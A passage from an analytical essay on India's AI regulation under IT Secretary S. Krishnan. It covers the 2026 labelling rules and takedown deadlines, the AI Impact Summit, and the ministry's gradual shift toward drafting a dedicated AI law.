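"Labelling something as AI-generated content offers people the opportunity to examine it," Krishnan said at an industry event, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. He added that the labelling duties would fall on social media platforms and on providers of AI tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all large companies with the technical means to comply.

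Mint's *AI-content labelling* (2025) reported that in December 2025 he told the news agency PTI that consultations were complete and that there had been no serious pushback from industry. That may have been true of labelling in principle, but his statement does not show that companies accepted the three-hour deadline, which was not in the draft they had seen.

Objections to the draft also came from outside industry. WITNESS (2025) sent comments to the ministry on 6 November, and MeitY adopted some of its advice, including the narrower definition and the removal of the 10% label. These changes improved the rules and show that the consultation had some effect. But WITNESS' main complaints about the final rules, over metadata and unreliable detection tools, concerned provisions already in the draft. It also objected to MeitY's later additions, including the filtering duty and a provision that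 lets platforms disclose a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim, without first telling the user.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also objected to the process. In *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), it argued that ten days was too short to build the necessary systems and that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe. It asked the government to pause the rules and consult again. Its example of AI-generated text, which nobody can reliably detect, is less persuasive because the final definition of synthetic content excludes text. The argument about over-removal is stronger, because a platform loses very little by wrongly deleting a satirical video but may lose its safe harbour if it wrongly keeps an unlawful one.

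The critics disagree about who has to comply. CCIA complains that the rules treat infrastructure providers and model developers like consumer platforms. WITNESS thinks the wording might cover developers but that in practice the burden will fall on platforms, and it wants developers to do more. Krishnan's remark about ChatGPT and Gemini suggests he meant the rules to cover at least companies that offer AI tools to the public.

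### The meeting of 25 February 2026

Five days after the rules took effect, MeitY met Google, Meta, ShareChat and several industry associations behind closed doors. ThePrint's *Govt refuses to dilute AI content rules* (2026), which relies on unnamed people who knew of the discussion, reports that the meeting lasted barely half an hour. Krishnan repeated that the government would not reconsider the rules and left after about 20 minutes, after which nobody discussed the rules further.

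The companies said that three hours was too short to get legal advice or have a person review the context, and that over-removal could affect satire, journalism and political comment. Officials replied that the same companies already met similar deadlines in other countries. They also referred to the recent scandal in which people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

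Krishnan also told the platforms that they should have started changing their products when the draft came out in October, since the government's intention was clear by then. MediaNama (2026) attributes this to him, citing the newsletter The Tech Trace. ThePrint reports much the same argument but attributes it to ministry officials generally.

The argument is reasonable for labelling, where the basic duties had been public for nearly four months. But a company that had prepared in October would have built a label covering a tenth of the screen, a requirement MeitY later dropped. The argument fails for the takedown deadline, because nobody could have prepared for a three-hour limit that was not in the draft. MediaNama (2026) filed a freedom of information request asking whom the ministry had consulted about the limit.

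This is one of the clearest records of Krishnan personally taking a hard line on AI regulation, though it doesn't show that the position was his own. Officials told the companies that the Prime Minister's Office was following the matter and that flexibility was limited, so he may have been able to offer few concessions.

MediaNama reported that Krishnan had ruled out extensions and exemptions, but the ministry seems to have been a little more patient in practice. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026) later reported that officials were giving platforms time to adapt their labelling systems to the rules if they could show the government on request that the technology worked.

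### The proposal for continuous labels

On 21 April 2026, two months after the labelling duty began, MeitY proposed that labels on synthetic video stay on screen throughout. The existing rule requires "prominent visibility" but doesn't specify for how long, so a notice in the opening seconds might satisfy it. Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026) attributes the proposal to platforms' poor compliance.

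A continuous label is useful because people often join a video midway or share a short extract from it. But it does not help against fraudsters who do not declare a clip and evade the detection tools.

The proposal joined a wider draft that MeitY had published on 30 March. The ministry extended the comment deadline to 7 May, according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). The most important part of the draft would make following MeitY's written advisories, directions and guidelines a condition of safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and stay consistent with the IT Act and the rules. Critics had argued that the 2024 advisories were not binding, and this change would largely defeat that argument for future advisories.

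Krishnan chaired a meeting with platforms about the wider draft in April. ThePrint reported that participants worried about users' liability, safe harbour and the government's growing powers. Krishnan said the ministry would revisit the draft to make it clearer, according to Outlook Business' *Stakeholders Flag Clarity Concerns Over New IT Rules; Govt Assures Flexibility*. His tone was much softer than in February, probably because he was now discussing a draft rather than defending rules already in force.

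The package was still unfinished in August. On 22 August an official said MeitY might bring the clause on advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Continuous labelling appears to have remained a proposal. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) covered an official statement from earlier that month about rules the government had already enacted or strengthened, including the shorter takedown times.

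### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY released the AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, two weeks after the labelling draft. They developed from an expert subcommittee's report, which the ministry had published for comment in January. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group led by the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, then drafted the final text.

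Krishnan told CNBC-TV18 that an expert group chaired by the principal scientific adviser had drafted the document, according to Storyboard18's *Curated content is being used without pay* (2026). In his December interview at CSIS, he called its contents recommendations that MeitY and the government would consider. He presumably had some influence on the document, however, because his ministry organised and published the work.

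The 68-page document sets out seven principles, one of which is "innovation over restraint". It advises the government to apply existing laws first and to encourage voluntary measures by companies. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, a risk assessment method suited to Indian conditions, and a role for the AI Safety Institute in testing and research. A governance group, advised by a committee of experts, would coordinate the ministries and regulators. In April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group and an expert committee.

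At CSIS, Krishnan emphasised voluntary compliance, saying that social media companies had a good record of it that the government could build on. Yet his ministry had already drafted a labelling requirement before the Guidelines came out, without first giving a voluntary scheme much time. The positions are compatible if deepfakes are a special case, a known harm that the IT Rules already covered. But a company that heard only the CSIS interview would have been surprised by the February meeting.

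### The India AI Impact Summit

The summit opened in Delhi on 16 February 2026, six days after MeitY notified the labelling rules. It was the fourth in a series that began with a 2023 meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first held in a developing country.

Krishnan told CSIS that India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" towards what AI could do for human development. He attributed this to Modi, who had repeatedly told officials to approach AI with optimism instead of fear. The change was therefore at least as much Modi's as Krishnan's.

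Krishnan offered reasons of his own. He argued that Indians see less to fear from AI because it threatens white-collar jobs, which make up a smaller share of employment in India than in rich countries. He also thought that AI could help poorer countries catch up, for example by supporting doctors where there are too few of them. The first argument is uncomfortable for India, because workers in its very large IT services industry do the kind of work he said AI threatens.

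Much of his role was organising and promoting the event. He described working groups on seven themes, co-chaired by India and about 14 other countries, and preparatory events in Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia and California. He was about to speak at another in Singapore. The exhibition was to fill more than 50,000 square metres and include over 400 startups, and bookings had already exceeded the space.

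He expected the summit to produce a leaders' declaration and expert documents on the seven themes, as well as company investments and business for startups. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the United States and Britain. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris.

The breadth of support is less impressive because the text's commitments were voluntary, and critics complained that they were too general to change what governments or companies did. The working groups produced material such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. Safe and trusted AI was one of the summit's seven themes, whereas safety had been the main theme at Bletchley Park.

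Leading AI companies separately promised to share anonymised information about how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages. Krishnan had said at CSIS that models need enough Indian data to reflect the country's languages and cultures, and the second promise could help with that. He had also promised "actual concrete outcomes" instead of talk, but the firmest obligations on AI and social media companies in India that week came from his ministry's labelling rules, which took effect on 20 February, the last day of the summit's original schedule.

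## From relying on existing law to drafting an AI law, December 2023 to December 2026

While MeitY was tightening the IT Rules, Krishnan repeatedly argued that India did not yet need a separate law on AI. He still held this view in January 2026, but in July he said the time for such a law had probably come. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but the ministry had not published it by early December.

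### Krishnan's statements up to January 2026

In December 2023, three months into the job, Krishnan told the India Internet Governance Forum that the country's existing arrangements for governing the internet were inadequate, and warned against repeating with AI the failure to regulate social media (Outlook Business, *Current Mechanism For Internet Governance Appears Inadequate*, 2023). But the same month he also promised a light touch, like the one that had let India's IT services industry flourish in the 1990s (Das, *AI regulations will ideally be light touch, though harm is concerning*, 2023).

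In May 2024 he told a summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, that India might benefit from regulating later than others because it could learn from their mistakes, according to Inc42. Chandrasekhar, then minister of state, had promised a draft regulatory framework by July. In July, Vaishnaw said that discussions were continuing and that regulation needed political consensus, according to Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*.

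At another CII event on 12 December 2024, Krishnan said the ministry did not want to "start with regulation", which would hurt innovation. Deccan Herald's *Work on to assess safety of AI* reports that he thought India had enough laws to deal with misrepresentation, expected the courts to settle copyright, and did not see existential risk as a reason to regulate AI. Instead, the ministry was working on a way to assess whether AI systems were safe and trustworthy. In a January 2025 interview with Grover (2025), *Will not rush in bringing Digital India Act*, he called the existing legal framework satisfactory for the moment.

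On 5 November 2025, at the release of the AI Governance Guidelines, he said that "regulation is not the priority today" but that the government "will not be found wanting" if it became necessary, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. On 8 December he told CSIS that in some areas it was "a little premature to legislate".

He told a meeting of the business association Assocham on 16 December that his "own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law" unless there was no alternative. He also warned that the government would not stand by if AI caused harm, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. Three days later the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

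By 20 January 2026 he was putting more weight on the exception. At an event held by the software industry body Nasscom, he said that there would be no AI Act "tomorrow, or in the next session of Parliament", but that India might need one in future. He also said that existing laws were adequate for now, according to the press report reproduced in LexisNexis' *AI labelling rules nearing finalisation, says IT Secretary S. Krishnan*.

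### The argument for waiting

Taken together, these statements amount to an argument with four parts:

1. Existing laws already cover the main harms. The IT Act and IT Rules deal with deepfakes, the DPDP Act with personal data, and intellectual property law with copyright.
2. Technology companies often comply voluntarily, as social media platforms have done.
3. Regulating too early could hold back innovation.
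4. India can watch how AI laws work in other countries and pass its own if it needs to.

This is an argument for delaying a law rather than ruling one out, so Krishnan could later support legislation without contradicting himself. The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether existing law and voluntary compliance were adequate.

### Does existing law cover the harms?

The argument holds up fairly well for deepfakes, because two high courts ordered material removed in 2026 without needing a deepfake statute. On 1 July the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts after Raghav Chadha, a member of Parliament, complained about deepfakes and altered images of himself, according to Nadkarni. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely linked a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing.

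But both victims were prominent politicians, who can get a hearing more easily than most people. Nadkarni reports that the Bombay court asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to court. MeitY had also needed to write new rules on synthetic media in February. Krishnan counted this as using existing law, which is formally correct because the ministry made the rules under the IT Act.

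The approach is weaker for chatbots, because most duties in the IT Rules fall on intermediaries, and a chatbot produces its own answers instead of carrying other people's content. In July 2026 Manish Tewari, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether chatbots and other generative AI services counted as intermediaries and could claim safe harbour. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, replied that it depended on the nature of the service, what the AI system did, and which provisions applied. He added that the IT Act applies regardless of the technology.

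If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named doctor has lost her licence, the doctor's options depend on whether the chatbot is an intermediary. If it is, the company may be able to claim safe harbour. If it is not, she can try to sue the company as the publisher, but the rules on complaints and takedowns may not apply. Prasada's reply does not settle the question. In 2024 Chandrasekhar had said that Gemini's answer about Modi broke the rules for intermediaries, which assumes that those rules apply to chatbots. Courts could decide this case by case, but a statute could settle it for every company at once.

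The DPDP Act was also a less complete answer than Krishnan implied. When he cited it in December 2025, the government had only just issued the detailed rules, and he acknowledged that they would take effect in stages over 18 months. Nadkarni says the act will be fully in effect on 13 May 2027. The act exempts personal data that people have made public, and exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) points out that it does not cover matters such as biased models and who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

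The courts have begun to apply existing law to AI copyright disputes, as Krishnan expected. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. It found, at this preliminary stage, that storing ANI's articles to train language models fell under the copyright exception for fair dealing.

### Do companies comply voluntarily?

This is the least convincing part of the argument, and Krishnan's earlier remarks weaken it. In December 2023 he cited social media as a regulatory failure that India should not repeat, but two years later, at CSIS, he cited it as evidence that voluntary compliance works. He might reconcile the two by saying that companies had obeyed the rules but the rules had required too little.

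MeitY's conduct in 2026 suggests it was less confident. It made labelling compulsory in February and was soon dissatisfied with platforms' compliance. Its spring draft also includes the clause tying safe harbour to the ministry's advisories, which AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) lists among the pending changes. MeitY would have little need for this clause if it trusted platforms to follow its advice voluntarily.

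That summer MeitY also sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements containing child sexual abuse material on its platforms. Researchers later reported that AI-generated abusive advertisements were still appearing on Meta's services. On 3 July, Krishnan complained that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, do not register in India (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

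These cases probably make compliance look worse than it is, because news outlets rarely report on platforms that follow the rules. Still, the Meta case involved one of the largest companies, in an area where the law was already clear.

### Would early rules hold back innovation?

The permission requirement in the March 2024 advisory is good evidence for Krishnan's position, because an equally vague statute would have been much harder to withdraw.

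But companies did not have a predictable environment in the meantime. The government sent mixed signals in early 2023, was quiet for nearly a year, and then issued the March 2024 advisory, which "jolted the industry" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A startup might reasonably prefer a clear law to such surprises.

MeitY made another surprising move in the summer of 2026, although it had little to do with AI. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames, MeitY gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action, and asked it to hold back the Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting. MeitY feared criminals would use the feature to impersonate people. Nadkarni notes that the dispute raised the question of whether safe harbour was becoming a way to approve products before launch. Such approval looks a lot like the permission demand that MeitY dropped in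 2024.

India's central bank showed that a regulator can act on AI without an AI law. In early June 2026 it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their weaknesses against cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models that banks use, including AI systems bought from other companies. This supports Krishnan's view of existing law, at least in sectors with a strong regulator, though chatbot companies have no regulator equivalent to the central bank.

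### The change of position in July 2026

On 3 July 2026, at a CII event on cybersecurity, Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He said existing law had been adequate for the government's initial concerns, which the ministry had addressed by making new rules under it. But the ministry might need to go further, he said, as AI developed and new threats emerged.

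Six days later he said the government would consult different groups and begin drafting. On 19 July, Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported an interview with the television channel NDTV Profit in which he gave more of his reasoning. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to some frontier models, the most capable AI systems. He took this as a sign of how far opinion had moved.

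India had also discussed regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative whose topics include AI infrastructure and access to computing power. Krishnan wanted mandatory safeguards for AI platforms, but without stifling innovation. He called this "a fine line" and said the work would take time.

The American example counters one common objection to an Indian law, that it would put India at a disadvantage while the United States left its companies alone, but it does not show what is missing from Indian law. Restricting who can use a powerful model is also very different from policing deepfakes, which had taken up most of MeitY's effort until then.

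Cybersecurity is a more specific explanation for the change. On 5 June, a month before Krishnan changed his position, a deputy governor of the central bank said the government was discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Concern about such models may well have influenced him, especially as he chose to announce the change at a cybersecurity event. But he did not say which new duties companies should have, or why MeitY could not impose them through the IT Rules.

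### Whether Krishnan led or followed

In public, Krishnan followed his minister, Vaishnaw, who had told the news agency PTI more than three weeks earlier that "there is a requirement for a new law". Vaishnaw's reason was that AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Nadkarni dates the interview to 11 June, but exchange4media quoted it on 10 June.

The idea predates Vaishnaw's interview. Aryan (2026) reported on 29 April, in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that senior officials expected the new AI Governance and Economic Group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies. The framework would cover every company offering AI tools in India, limit what their products may do, and provide sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing them. Aryan does not name the officials, so Krishnan may have been one of them, or they may have been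 trying to persuade him.

Krishnan said on 3 July that he and Vaishnaw had "both been on record earlier" that they would consider regulation when the time was right. This is true of Krishnan, who had said something similar in November, December and January. He changed his position on timing, but he never ruled out a law.

But his July statements are weaker evidence of what he personally wanted than his remark at Assocham. If he disagreed with his minister in July about the need for a law, he could hardly have said so at a public event. In December 2025, however, he could have defended the government's policy without mentioning his own inclination. Most likely, he preferred to avoid new laws but came to accept one after his minister publicly asked for it, and the new cyber risks may also have changed his mind.

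### The consultation paper and its delay

When reporters asked on 3 July when a law would come, Krishnan said that officials could "prepare draft legislation" but that he could not comment on when it would appear. A secretary can organise the consultation, supervise the drafting and advise the minister, but the Cabinet decides whether to send a bill to Parliament, which then decides whether it becomes law.

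Amending the IT Rules is much quicker than passing a new statute because it doesn't require a bill. The labelling rules, for example, took four months from first draft to taking effect. The government accepted a slower process that depends more on politicians when it chose a new statute.

On 8 October 2026, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said he would "request the department" to produce a consultation paper on AI regulation, and promised it within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and retraining among the consultation paper's planned subjects. Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) quotes him as saying the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI".

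He also said that regulating AI would take technical solutions as well as law, with industry bearing the primary responsibility. That leaves open whether a law would set binding safety duties and let companies choose how to meet them, or mostly repeat the voluntary approach that Krishnan had defended at CSIS.

On 23 October Vaishnaw said AI's risks now justified a law, but he promised the paper only in the "coming weeks", according to EconoTimes. The process was still at an early stage. Krishnan had spoken of beginning to draft in July, but three months later the ministry had not yet published the questions it wanted people to answer. Asking first is sensible, given what happened when MeitY issued its permission demand without doing so.

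The original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to recent developments in advanced models. The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption.

The explanation is plausible, since a paper planned mainly around deepfakes and harm to users might need substantial changes to cover models that threaten encryption. But advanced models will keep developing, so the same reason could justify another delay in the spring. The ministry can also use a consultation paper to seek comments on risks it does not yet fully understand.

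Even if the paper appears soon, the ministry still has to collect comments and write a bill before the Cabinet and Parliament can consider it. The data protection law took just over five years from its first draft bill, in July 2018, to its passage in August 2023. Krishnan is due to retire in June 2027, so his successor may well be the one to finish the AI law.
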